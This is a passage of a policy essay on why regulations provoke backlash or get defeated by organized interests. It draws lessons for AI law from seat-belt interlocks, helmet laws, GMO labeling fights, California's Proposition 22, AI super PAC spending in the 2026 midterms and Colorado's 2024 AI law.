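The third mechanism helps explain why a resented policy can last for years and then end quickly. Denmark used to limit nitrogen pollution mainly by capping how much nitrogen farmers could apply to their land. Daugbjerg and Bazzan (2026), in *When negative feedback becomes self-undermining*, found that negative feedback against the cap built up but undermined it only when a viable alternative emerged. An AI licensing law could similarly look stable until its critics drafted a plausible replacement.

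Patashnik (2023), in *Countermobilization*, traces backlash to policies that impose losses, overreach, or challenge arrangements people are strongly attached to. His earlier *Limiting Policy Backlash* (2019) notes that people also mobilize even when no money is at stake, if they believe a policy disrespects their values or their standing in society.

In an interview for Trending Globally's *How backlash came to define American politics* (2024), Patashnik said that besides a grievance, opponents need means, such as money and knowledge of how politics works, and an opportunity, usually politicians or other groups who see something to gain by joining them.

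Some policies that looked likely to cause a backlash therefore didn't. SoRelle's (2025) review of *Countermobilization* mentions three of the book's examples: the deregulation of air traffic control, the bailout of savings and loan associations, and the extension of welfare benefits to people with felony drug convictions. The bailout cost American taxpayers more than $120 billion, which gave them a reason to object. But politicians of both parties had been close to the failed lenders, so campaigning on the issue was probably risky for either party.

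SoRelle objects that Patashnik's definition of backlash covers a lot of ordinary politics, since groups that stand to lose money always lobby, and suggests keeping the word for reactions to a real or perceived loss of status. By that standard, an AI developer fighting an audit requirement is just protecting its interests, while users who feel that a law treats them like children or suspects are closer to a backlash. The distinction is useful because money can sometimes settle a complaint about financial loss but does little for one about status.

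### The car that would not start

Only 11% to 14% of Americans wore seat belts in the early 1970s, according to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for car safety, wanted to protect the rest with airbags, which work without the driver doing anything. When it became clear that airbags would be late, the agency required an ignition interlock in every 1974-model car as a stopgap. The engine would start only if the driver was seated and the front belts were latched or pulled out more than four inches.

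At first the interlock sharply raised belt use. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes a study in six urban areas in which 59% of drivers in 1974 cars wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 models that had only a buzzer and a light. A government survey of 19 cities found rates of 67% and 28%. But many motorists disconnected the interlock or found a way around it, and the gains shrank.

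NHTSA had some warning of this. Before issuing the rule, it paid for a study of rental cars in which a third of the drivers said they would disconnect such a system in their own car. Drivers with the more demanding systems liked them less. The study also found no significant difference in belt use between cars with interlocks and cars with buzzers, so the evidence at the time did not show that the extra irritation would increase belt use.

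Many drivers complained to Congress about the interlock. The Yale law professor Jerry Mashaw says in *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire* (Roos, 2020) that Congress received more letters about it than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", President Nixon's dismissal of the Watergate prosecutor. Congress then barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks or continuous buzzers, and the agency settled for a light and a chime that lasted four to eight seconds. In a test at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of rental-car drivers with the new reminder wore belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no reminder.

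In 2004, long after the interlock itself was gone, the National Academies reported that the 1974 law still prevented NHTSA from requiring technologies of this kind. So a backlash can keep regulators from using a whole method for decades, including milder versions that people might have accepted. In a much later survey reported in The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, only 32% favored an ignition interlock, but more than 80% favored stronger reminders. More than half preferred an interlock on the gearshift to other types. Unlike the 1974 version, that design would let drivers start the engine and warm up the car before buckling up.

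A badly received law requiring government approval of AI models could lead to the same result. Congress might repeal it and also forbid any federal agency to delay a model's release.

### Motorcycle helmets

States passed motorcycle helmet laws to keep federal highway money. In 1966, when no state had such a law, Congress threatened to withhold part of a state's highway funding unless it required all motorcyclists to wear helmets. By 1975, 47 states had complied, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motorcycle Safety*. Congress dropped the threat in 1976, partly because the government was about to carry it out against California, Illinois and Utah. By 1979, 27 states had repealed their laws.

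Nationally, deaths per 10,000 motorcycles rose 36%, from 6.7 in 1976 to 9.1 in 1979. The repeals alone cannot explain an increase that large, since many states kept their laws. Comparing states that repealed their laws with states that kept them gives better estimates. In *Helmet use, helmet use laws, and motorcyclist fatalities*, Watson, Zador and Wilks (1981) estimated that repeal increased fatal injuries by about 40%. A later analysis, *Motorcyclist Fatalities and the Repeal of Mandatory Helmet Wearing Laws*, lowered the estimate to 28%, plus or minus 4, and found that in 24 of 26 cases deaths rose more after repeal than in the states that kept their laws.

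These deaths did not bring the laws back. Congress tried new financial incentives in 1991 and repealed them in 1995, after which more states dropped their laws. Pennsylvania repealed its law in 2003, after 35 years (Cherry, 2010, *Repeal of the Pennsylvania motorcycle helmet law*). *The human cost of allowing unhelmeted motorcycling in the United States* (Teoh, 2025) found that 17 states and the District of Columbia still required helmets for all riders. It estimated that 22,058 fewer motorcyclists would have died between 1976 and 2022 if every state had required all riders to wear helmets.

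States repealed the laws even though most people probably approved of them. In a survey that the Congressional Research Service cites, 81% of vehicle occupants favored helmet laws for all riders, as did 51% of the motorcyclists among them. But the riders who objected cared much more than anyone else. In some states, the name of their organization, ABATE, stood for "American Brotherhood Against Totalitarian Enactments". The more moderate American Motorcyclist Association encouraged its members to wear helmets but opposed requiring adults to, which suggests that riders objected more to the compulsion than to the helmet.

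Opponents also offered an alternative, better rider training, as Jacobs and Weaver's third mechanism would predict. In California, novices who took a training course had less than half the crash rate of untrained novices for six months, after which the difference shrank. The eight-second chime that replaced the interlock did even less. An alternative can evidently help end a rule even if it doesn't match the rule's effect. Opponents of mandatory AI testing could offer a voluntary safety pledge in the same way.

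### The 55 mph speed limit

Congress set a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour in 1974 to save fuel during the Arab oil embargo. Highway deaths fell by about 9,100 that year, partly because people drove less. The Transportation Research Board's *55* (1984) credited slower and more even speeds with 3,000 to 5,000 of the lives saved. As the fuel shortage eased, safety became the main argument for keeping the limit.

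The same report estimated that the limit was still saving 2,000 to 4,000 lives a year in 1983, while adding about seven hours to each highway user's time on the road. A national poll found 76% in favor of it, with large majorities in every region. Three years after the report came out, Congress began to dismantle the limit.

Part of the explanation is that people's driving did not match what they told pollsters. The Transportation Research Board later recalled that most motorists were exceeding the limit by 1984. They still drove more slowly than before, averaging 59 mph on rural interstates in 1983 compared with 65 in 1973, so the rule kept much of its practical effect. But a law that most people break every week is easy to ridicule. People who drove for a living, such as truckers and traveling salespeople, also lost far more than seven hours a year.

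Politicians were slow to take advantage of the 55 mph speed limit's unpopularity. According to *The High Cost of the 55 MPH Speed Limit*, a critique by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, anyone who opposed the limit risked looking indifferent to highway deaths, and there was little pressure for repeal until President Reagan endorsed it. In April 1987 Congress let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstates, and 38 states did so by the end of the year. Congress abolished the national limit in December 1995.

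*The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities* (Farmer, 2019) estimated that higher state limits led to 36,760 additional deaths between 1993 and 2017. Lave and Elias, whose work Farmer cites, had argued that the 1987 change reduced deaths overall because it let police move to more dangerous roads. Either way, drivers could notice the time they saved, while any change in deaths was visible only in statistics.

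### Why seat-belt laws lasted

Public opinion gave reason to expect that laws requiring people to wear seat belts would fail too. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over policies that forced people to buckle up, whether through technology or fines. Roos writes that when Michigan legislator David Hollister proposed a seat-belt law in the early 1980s, some of the hate mail compared him to Hitler. Only 14% of Americans regularly wore belts then, about the same share as in the year of the interlock.

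Carmakers now wanted the laws. In 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole ordered carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic belts, but offered to drop the requirement if states covering two-thirds of the population passed seat-belt laws by April 1989. Every new car already had belts, so persuading legislators was much cheaper for the industry than installing airbags. It set up a lobby, Traffic Safety Now, and sent top executives to state capitals. New York's law took effect in December 1984, and by 1992 seat-belt laws covered 93% of Americans. But too few of the laws met Dole's conditions by the deadline, so carmakers had to install the airbags as well.

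The backlash against seat-belt laws stayed small. Two states, Massachusetts and Nebraska, repealed their laws by referendum, according to the *Seat Belt Laws Fact Sheet* from the National Motorists Association, a drivers' group that opposes such laws. Both later passed new ones. By 2020 only New Hampshire had no seat-belt law for adults.

| Rule | What people noticed | Who would lose money without the rule | Outcome |
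|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition interlock | A car that would not start | No large group | Banned by Congress after 14 months |
| Helmet laws | Headgear on every ride | State governments, until 1976 | 27 repeals in three years |
| 55 mph limit | Longer journeys | State governments, until 1995 | Loosened after 13 years, abolished after 21 |
| Seat-belt laws | A belt, and a possible fine | Carmakers, until 1989 | Still in force in 49 states |

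Carmakers' support can explain why seat-belt laws passed, but not why the laws survived after the industry lost its reason to support them. Habit better explains their survival. Belt use among drivers rose from 11% in 1980 to 49% in 1990, and 91.3% of adults in front seats wore belts in 2025. A driver who buckles up without thinking no longer experiences the law as a burden. Habit doesn't remove the burden of a speed limit, which still makes every trip longer, or of a helmet law for motorcyclists who value riding bareheaded for its own sake.

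Most of the laws were also mild at first, whereas the interlock required full compliance from every driver from the first day. In 2002, police in 32 states could ticket a driver for an unfastened belt only after stopping the car for another offense. Belt use in states with these weaker laws, counting New Hampshire, was 69%, compared with 80% where police could stop a driver for the belt alone. States gave up some safety in the early years, but several tightened their laws in the 1990s, when more people were in the habit of wearing belts.

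### What provokes a backlash

All four rules inconvenienced people every day without a benefit those people could see. These features may make a backlash possible, but they don't make it inevitable, since seat-belt laws share them.

The number of people a rule affects has a less obvious effect. Weston (2023), in *Paternalism in Historical Context*, shows that it mattered a great deal in Britain. Parliament authorized compulsory motorcycle helmets in 1962 with only two members objecting, partly because few members or voters rode motorcycles. A seat-belt law, which affected about half the population, needed ten attempts between 1973 and 1981. In the United States, motorcyclists were also a small minority, but they defeated helmet laws in most of the country. They could lobby dozens of state legislatures instead of a single Parliament. A small group that feels strongly about a rule therefore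 threatens it most where power is divided, as it is over American AI policy.

Local allies seem to make the largest difference. Doctors, insurers and the police supported helmet laws, but none of them had as much to lose in state legislatures as carmakers did in the 1980s. State governments had defended helmet laws only to protect their highway funds. Once that money was safe, few of the laws' supporters cared as much as the riders who opposed them.

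### AI rules that users would notice

Identity and age checks are the AI rules most likely to repeat the history of the interlock, because they stop people from using something until they comply. When Britain began enforcing age checks on pornography and some other online material in July 2025, more than 500,000 people signed a petition to repeal the law, and many users evaded the checks with software that disguised their location, but the government kept the law. Age checks on chatbots would have support from parents, an advantage the interlock didn't have. Checks on adults who want to use a powerful model for biology or computer security would lack that support too, but they would affect far fewer people.

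Refused requests could be even more irritating. A nurse who asks about a fatal dose, or a student who asks how a computer virus works, usually has a good reason and may be refused several times a week. Frontier AI laws mostly let developers decide what their models refuse, so users tend to blame the company. They would be more likely to blame the law if a statute listed forbidden topics, or if companies began telling users that the law required the refusals.

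People notice a delayed release mainly when others already have the product. Apple kept its AI features off iPhones in the European Union until the spring of 2025, months after Americans had them, and blamed EU competition rules. If a safety review held up a model in one country, its developer could likewise blame the review, and opposition politicians could easily use the delay to attack the rule. A delay that applied everywhere would be less noticeable because no other country would have the model.

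Withdrawing a model already in use would be riskier than delaying a new one. In August 2025 OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Users attached to GPT-4o protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. If a regulator had ordered the removal, those users could have blamed the government. This is close to what Patashnik means by challenging an attachment.

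Higher prices are a smaller danger for most frontier AI rules. Suppose a developer with 200 million users had to pay $20 million for an annual audit (both numbers are invented). Passing on the whole cost would add 10 cents a year to each user's bill. But people can blame a rule for price rises it didn't cause, as has happened with carbon pricing.

Users would hardly notice rules that require developers to publish safety plans, report incidents, have their internal practices audited or protect whistleblowers. This may be one reason American frontier AI laws have met so little popular resistance. Such rules could still affect users indirectly, for example if an audit led a developer to refuse more requests.

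### Limiting a backlash, and the cost of hiding a rule

In a 2019 article, Patashnik recommends ways to prevent backlash, mainly against policies that help consumers, poorer people and other poorly organized groups. He advises policymakers to assess the risk of backlash before they act and to consider whether a policy might threaten people's identity or status. He also recommends dividing potential opposing groups, winning over some partisan opponents, and making a program more redistributive only once it is established. Seat-belt laws followed a similar sequence, starting with weak enforcement. An AI law could begin with reporting requirements and add stricter duties once developers had the staff and systems to meet them.

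In the 2024 interview, Patashnik also recommended incentives over penalties, citing the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which subsidized clean energy and had provoked little public anger. But in July 2025, Congress ended or shortened many of the act's tax credits. Avoiding a backlash evidently doesn't protect a policy from a hostile majority. A subsidy for AI safety research would be just as exposed, and it would not bind any developer.

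Patashnik also suggests relying more on taxes that people don't easily notice, but voters can't judge a policy if the government has hidden what it costs them. He acknowledges in the interview that peaceful countermobilization is "at the heart of pluralist democracy", because it lets people show how strongly they feel. If legislators wrote every AI rule so that users never noticed it, companies and officials would decide what AI systems may refuse to do, and the public would have little say.

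Complaints can also improve a rule. Drivers who wrote to Congress in 1974 were right that NHTSA had not tested the interlock properly, and a longer trial might have produced a version they would accept. AI regulators could reduce the nuisance without concealing the rule, for example by requiring developers to tell users when they refuse a request because of a legal duty, and to offer a quick way to appeal. Some users would complain more, but the regulator would learn which refusals were pointless before those users complained to Congress.

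## How organized interests fight rules with money and lobbying

Companies can also defeat a rule that most people support. In 2012, polls showed that Californians favored labels on genetically modified food by a wide margin, but they voted against the labels after food and seed companies spent about $46 million opposing them. In 2026, AI investors and executives tried to influence Congress with similar methods, but the candidates they backed lost most of the close races. Campaign spending seems to overcome public opinion mainly when a rule is complicated and few people are paying attention.

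### Who pays and who gains

The American economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose an AI rule costs three developers $100 million each per year and benefits 250 million adults by $2 each (these numbers are invented). The public gains $500 million and the developers lose $300 million, so the rule is worth having. But any one developer would gladly pay lobbyists $10 million to defeat it, while hardly any adult would spend an afternoon defending it. As with Medicare, people benefit whether or not they help defend the policy, and AI safety groups have nothing like AARP's insurance to attract members.

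In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson distinguished four types of politics by whether a policy's costs and benefits each fall on a small group or on nearly everyone.

| Costs | Benefits | Wilson's name | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Spread out | Entrepreneurial politics | Audits of frontier developers |
| Spread out | Concentrated | Client politics | A law shielding developers from lawsuits |
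| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group politics | Making developers pay authors for training data |
| Spread out | Spread out | Majoritarian politics | Tax money for a testing institute |

Most frontier AI rules are examples of entrepreneurial politics. Such rules pass only if somebody gets the public interested, as the consumer advocate Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. For AI, state legislators such as Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York did much of that work. The problem is that the entrepreneur then moves on, while the regulated companies still deal with the regulator every week. Wiener, who wrote California's 2025 frontier AI law, won a seat in Congress in November 2026, according to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026), so somebody else in Sacramento will have to keep that law up to date.

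Legislators can change who bears a rule's costs and who benefits from it by redrafting it. Broad AI laws such as Colorado's put costs on many ordinary employers and lenders, which brought far more lobbies into the fight. A frontier AI law that also overrides state laws benefits developers, so they might support it. Developers are also divided over regulation, which helps explain why both sides of the AI debate had rich donors in 2026.

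### Why waiting to regulate has a price

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that legislators who wait to understand a technology before regulating it may lose the chance to regulate it at all. They learn about its harms mostly by watching people use it, but meanwhile the industry grows and turns some of its wealth into political power. By the time legislators know which rule is best, the industry may be able to block it.

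Suppose legislators need eight years to work out the best rule, but starting in year five, the industry can block any rule it dislikes. Waiting for the best rule then means getting none. A rougher law passed in year four would be better, as long as somebody can correct it later.

Callander lists four things that give an industry political weight:

- the number of votes among its workers and suppliers
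- how sympathetic the public is to its message
- money
- where its votes are, given the electoral system

In late 2026 the American AI industry was strong on only one of these, money. Frontier developers employ few people compared with carmakers, and data centers spread the industry across the country without making it popular. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September CNN poll in which more than 75% of Americans had fears and concerns about the growth of AI. Callander expected the industry to become politically stronger the longer policymakers delayed. It became much richer after 2025, but its public standing got worse, so delay didn't help it as much as the theory predicts. That could change, because the industry can wait for public anger to fade as long as it keeps its money.

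The early companies also use their influence against competitors. Callander warns that they can lobby for standards that suit their own technology, which pushes later companies to copy it. An AI law requiring the testing methods of today's largest developers could discourage a safer design that those methods don't fit.

One of Callander's remedies is to give authority to a dedicated agency early, since undoing that would usually take a supermajority in the Senate. Callander wonders how different finance would look if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the abuses of the 2000s instead of after them. But in 2025 the Trump administration halted most of the bureau's work without repealing the law that created it. Creating an agency early may help get rules made, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will enforce them.

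### Food labels in California and Vermont

California's Proposition 37 would have required labels on most genetically modified food sold in stores. In a September 2012 poll, 61% of voters supported it and 25% opposed it. By late October support had fallen to 44%, and in November the measure lost with 48.6% of the vote.

Opponents outspent supporters by about five to one. The seed company Monsanto alone gave around $8 million. Opponents mostly used their advertisements to attack the details of the measure rather than genetic modification itself. They warned of higher grocery bills and of lawsuits against farmers and shopkeepers, and they mocked the exemptions. For example, pet food containing meat would have needed a label, but a steak would not. People could therefore support labels and still vote against this proposal.

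Support for ballot measures often falls as a vote approaches, even without a rich opponent, and several newspapers also opposed Proposition 37. But much the same thing happened in Washington State and Oregon. About two-thirds of Washington voters favored a labeling measure in September 2013, but it narrowly lost in November after opponents spent $22 million. A food industry trade group had collected money from its members and spent it under its own name, so voters couldn't see which companies were paying. A court later fined the group $18 million. Oregon's measure failed in 2014 by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million.

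Supporters then won in Vermont, where the legislature decided the issue and there was no statewide vote for the industry to influence with advertising. The governor signed a labeling law in May 2014. A trade group sued, but a federal judge refused to block the law, and it took effect on July 1, 2016. Several large food companies, including General Mills, started labeling products nationwide because separate packages for a state of about 625,000 people made little sense.

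The Vermont law lasted four weeks. On July 29 President Obama signed a federal labeling law that overrode state ones immediately but gave the Agriculture Department two years to write its own rules. Companies could put the information behind a scannable code instead of printing it in words, and they didn't have to comply until January 2022. The federal law was a compromise, since some companies had wanted a purely voluntary system. Vermont's law helped produce a national requirement, but that requirement was weaker and became mandatory more than five years later. A federal AI law could leave a similar gap if it canceled state laws on the day it passed and its own duties started later.

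The companies may also have misjudged how labels would affect them, since the rule they fought could have made people trust them more. The economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found that after labels appeared in Vermont, opposition to genetically modified food fell there by about 19% compared with the rest of the country.

### A labor rule overturned at the ballot box

Companies have a harder job when a rule is already law and they need voters to approve a change. California's ride-hailing companies succeeded in 2020, at enormous expense. AB 5, a law passed in 2019, required companies to treat most workers as employees unless, among other things, the work fell outside the company's usual business. Uber had little basis for arguing that driving passengers fell outside its usual business. In August 2020 a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to reclassify their drivers. Both companies threatened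 to suspend service in the state, and an appeals court then put the order on hold.

The companies had already prepared a replacement, Proposition 22, which kept drivers as independent contractors but gave them some benefits, such as a minimum rate of pay while on a trip. Uber, Lyft and three delivery companies spent about $200 million on it, roughly ten times what unions and other opponents spent. The companies also sent messages to riders and drivers through their apps. In a September poll, 39% of likely voters supported the measure, 36% opposed it and 25% were undecided. It passed with almost 59% of the vote.

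Many voters in this case had no firm view about how the law should classify drivers, so the money didn't have to overcome a hostile majority. Voters did know they might lose a service they used. The pandemic also made it harder for opponents to campaign in person, and the companies were offering drivers something, so the vote doesn't show what the money would have achieved alone.

The companies also made their victory hard to undo. The legislature can amend Proposition 22 only with a seven-eighths majority in each house, and only in ways that further its purpose. Any other change needs another statewide vote. Six of the 40 state senators can therefore block an amendment in the legislature.

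Keeping drivers as contractors also denied them the right to form a union under federal law. *Policy Feedback as Political Weapon*, by the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, examines laws that weaken a policy's likely defenders. It shows that state laws backed by conservative networks caused large and lasting falls in the membership and revenue of public sector unions, and made public employees less active in politics. Opponents of a safety rule could similarly weaken its defenders by cutting the grants of researchers who find dangerous flaws in models.

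Even Proposition 22 did not completely settle the matter. The California Supreme Court upheld it in 2024, but a lower court had already struck down a clause that made it very hard for legislators to let drivers bargain collectively. In 2025 the legislature gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionize as contractors, in a deal that also cut the companies' insurance costs.

About half of American states let citizens put laws on the ballot. An AI company could write a mild safety law, pay for the campaign and include a similar provision to stop legislators from changing it. Safety advocates could do the same with a strict law, but the provision that stopped legislators from weakening it would also stop them from updating it, so the law would be more likely to become outdated as AI changes.

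### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI donors worked mainly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates. The largest pro-industry network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million, according to Gage. The network supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws.

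The main pro-regulation network is Public First. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit connected with the network, on the condition that none of the money go to elections, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry. Their supporters include technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

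"Pro-industry" and "pro-regulation" are rough labels. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website notes that both large networks support some guardrails and overlap on protecting children online. After one primary, Leading the Future said it would keep backing supporters of a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

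AI super PACs spent between $72 million and $79 million on congressional races, depending on who is counting. Gage's figures, which run to November 6, break down as follows:

| Side | Spending on federal candidates |
|---|---|
| Pro-industry | $27.9 million |
| Pro-regulation | $44.4 million |
| Total | $72.3 million |

The higher figure comes from a tracker run by the writer Molly White, which Stan (2026) cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Neither total covers all the spending. Nonprofits that don't disclose their donors also spent money, and KERA News (2026) found that Leading the Future had funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

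Olson's theory would not predict that the pro-regulation side would spend more. But the theory is about large groups whose members each have little at stake, and this money came largely from wealthy people and organizations. A few such donors can stand in for a public that won't organize, but the rules they defend then depend on them, and they could change their minds or run short of money.

Totals that combine AI and cryptocurrency spending are much larger. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) put the two industries' spending at $250 million, about $170 million of it from crypto. In a first tally the morning after the election, the side backed by crypto or AI money had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by then, but the most expensive loss, a Senate race in Ohio, involved $64 million of crypto money. In White's fuller count nine days later, the main crypto network,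 Fairshake, had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, though about half of its money had backed losing candidates.

Fairshake's record is relevant to AI because Leading the Future's founders copied its method. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. The Argument judged that this and similar victories probably made other candidates wary of opposing crypto. Brown won back a Senate seat in 2026 despite the $64 million.

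### Money in the primaries

The AI networks spent most of their money in primaries. Sledge found that they put $50.7 million into these races, and that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's frontier AI law, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Supporters of AI regulation spent $19 million on the other side, according to Fortune (2026). Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI agenda, so the industry's win did not weaken support for the policy.

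The industry's advertisements rarely mentioned AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Arms of Leading the Future paid for one that promoted a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA" and another that promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior." The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Leading the Future's network spent about $372,000 airing a similar advertisement for Gober, who won the primary. That advertisement's closest reference to AI was a line about technology investment to "defeat China."

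Funding campaigns without mentioning the industry is a sensible tactic when the industry is unpopular, since it earns a politician's gratitude without reminding voters of the issue. AI and crypto groups avoided talking about their industries in the Illinois primaries, but Fortune (2026) reported in March that their spending itself became controversial.

### Did voters punish the industry?

Leading the Future spent more to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, than it did on any other general election candidate. Estimates of its spending on that race range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Gage counts two more losses for the network, in competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina, though White lists the North Carolina money as primary spending. Another pro-AI group, Alliance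 for a Better Future, backed losing Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa. On the other side, every candidate that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed in the general election lost.

The Democratic wave in the 2026 midterms would have made pro-AI groups look weak and AI skeptics look strong even if voters had not turned on candidates with AI money. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. They also won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932, according to Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Rouhandeh's figures show that pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, while skeptics of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats.

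Public First supported candidates of both parties, so its results can help separate the two explanations. If voters were rewarding support for AI regulation, the Republicans it supported should have done well too. The table uses the results Gage names and leaves out candidates Leading the Future backed in safe seats.

| Network | Its Democrats | Its Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (pro-industry) | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |
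| Public First (pro-regulation) | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |

All five Democrats won, compared with one of the eight Republicans. A candidate's party predicted the result much better than the source of the AI money did. In Florida's 25th District, where the two predicted different winners, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future, beat the Republican supported by Public First. The table is suggestive at best, because it covers only 13 candidates and the networks chose them for their own reasons. A better test would compare the swing to the Democrats in races with AI money and in similar races without it.

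There is also some evidence of punishment. Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, lost after Guardrails Alliance opposed him, and a Democratic wave can't explain his loss. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

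The clearest evidence comes from local votes on data centers, where people weren't choosing between the parties' congressional candidates. The industry lost 40 of 41 ballot measures in ten states. But opposition to data centers doesn't necessarily mean support for frontier AI laws. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, seems right to conclude that AI determined how people voted only in certain local races and ballot measures.

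The industry groups don't accept that they were beaten. Leading the Future, which still has more than $20 million, called its campaign "a multi-cycle effort" and pointed to 2028. Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 92% of its races, which White attributes to spending on candidates who were going to win anyway. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October, before the vote, that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

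Before the New York primary, White told Michigan Public in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that a major purpose of the spending was to send a message to other candidates. Sherrod Brown's victory has made that message harder to send. In his victory speech, included in Hendrix's *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (2026), Brown declared, "I do not work for data centers." Other members of Congress have seen him defy the technology industry's money and win, and they will act on what they believe happened, even if the wave would have carried him to victory anyway.

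### When money beats opinion

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually gets its way on technical questions that few voters follow. Legislators depend on companies for expertise on these questions and lose no votes by agreeing with them. Once an issue becomes prominent, politicians have to worry about voters, and lobbyists lose much of their influence.

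Plenty of coverage wasn't enough to save Proposition 37's food labels. The measure was vulnerable because voters liked a simple idea but had to decide on a complicated text. The advertisements gave them reasons to doubt the text, and voters in doubt tend to keep things as they are. A data center measure is much harder to attack this way because people already know whether they want a data center nearby. A proposal to require audits of AI developers would be more like Proposition 37. It polls well, but few voters could explain what an auditor would check or which companies should be exempt.

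Lobbies are also better at preventing change than at producing it. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the richer side had only a small advantage and that on most issues nothing changed for years. This inertia helps the industry until an AI law passes, but afterward it helps the law's supporters, because the industry then has to find a majority for repeal.

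An industry may not need to repeal a law if it can change the details. The federal labeling law for genetically modified food let the Agriculture Department decide which foods the law covered, and the department exempted many highly refined ingredients, such as sugar and oil, if tests could not detect modified genetic material in them. Few shoppers knew that anyone was making this decision. AI laws leave similar questions to officials, including how much computing power brings a model under the law and how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. A developer that could never win a public vote against incident reporting could still persuade an agency to define "incident" so narrowly that the developer would have almost nothing to report.

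## How broad AI laws were cut back before they applied: Colorado and the European Union

Companies often have their best chance to change an AI law before it takes effect. Colorado passed the first broad American AI law in May 2024 and replaced it two years later without ever enforcing it. The European Union's amendment to its AI Act entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply.

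### Why the waiting period is dangerous

Most big regulations have a phase-in period between passage and the date when companies must comply, which gives companies time to prepare and officials time to write the detailed rules. This is also when a law has the fewest supporters. Opponents can already forecast its costs, but nobody has yet used it to overturn a bad decision by a computer, and the auditors and compliance staff who might later defend it still have little to lose if it is cut back.

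Missing guidance makes the forecasts worse. If a law requires "reasonable care" and no regulator has explained what that means, a cautious lawyer will tell the company to budget for the most expensive interpretation.

Companies also have less reason to prepare if they expect the law to change. Suppose a company can prepare early for $300,000 or in a last-minute rush for $500,000 (both figures are invented). If p is the chance that legislators scrap the duty before the deadline, waiting costs (1 − p) × $500,000 on average, which is less than $300,000 when p is above 40%. If many companies make this calculation, few are ready as the deadline approaches, and their lack of readiness becomes an argument for postponing it. A postponement then gives companies reason to raise their estimate of p.

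The number of organizations that an AI law covers can also grow before the law takes effect. When Colorado passed its 2024 law, the legislature's nonpartisan analysts assumed it would not apply to any existing state computer system. Two years later, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026) explained that many ordinary software products had since added generative AI features, so the state's technology office had to catalog its systems and assess their risks. By then, the state government was also worried about the cost.

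### Colorado's 2024 law

Senate Bill 24-205 aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination by AI systems that make, or play a substantial part in, decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. An example is hiring software that unfairly rejects older or disabled applicants. According to the legislature's summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), the bill required both developers, who make these systems, and deployers, who use them, to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. A company that completed specified tasks, such as assessing a system's impact, would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to prove otherwise.

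The law therefore covered employers, landlords and lenders as well as technology companies, though Workforce Bulletin noted that some deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees were exempt from its most demanding requirements.

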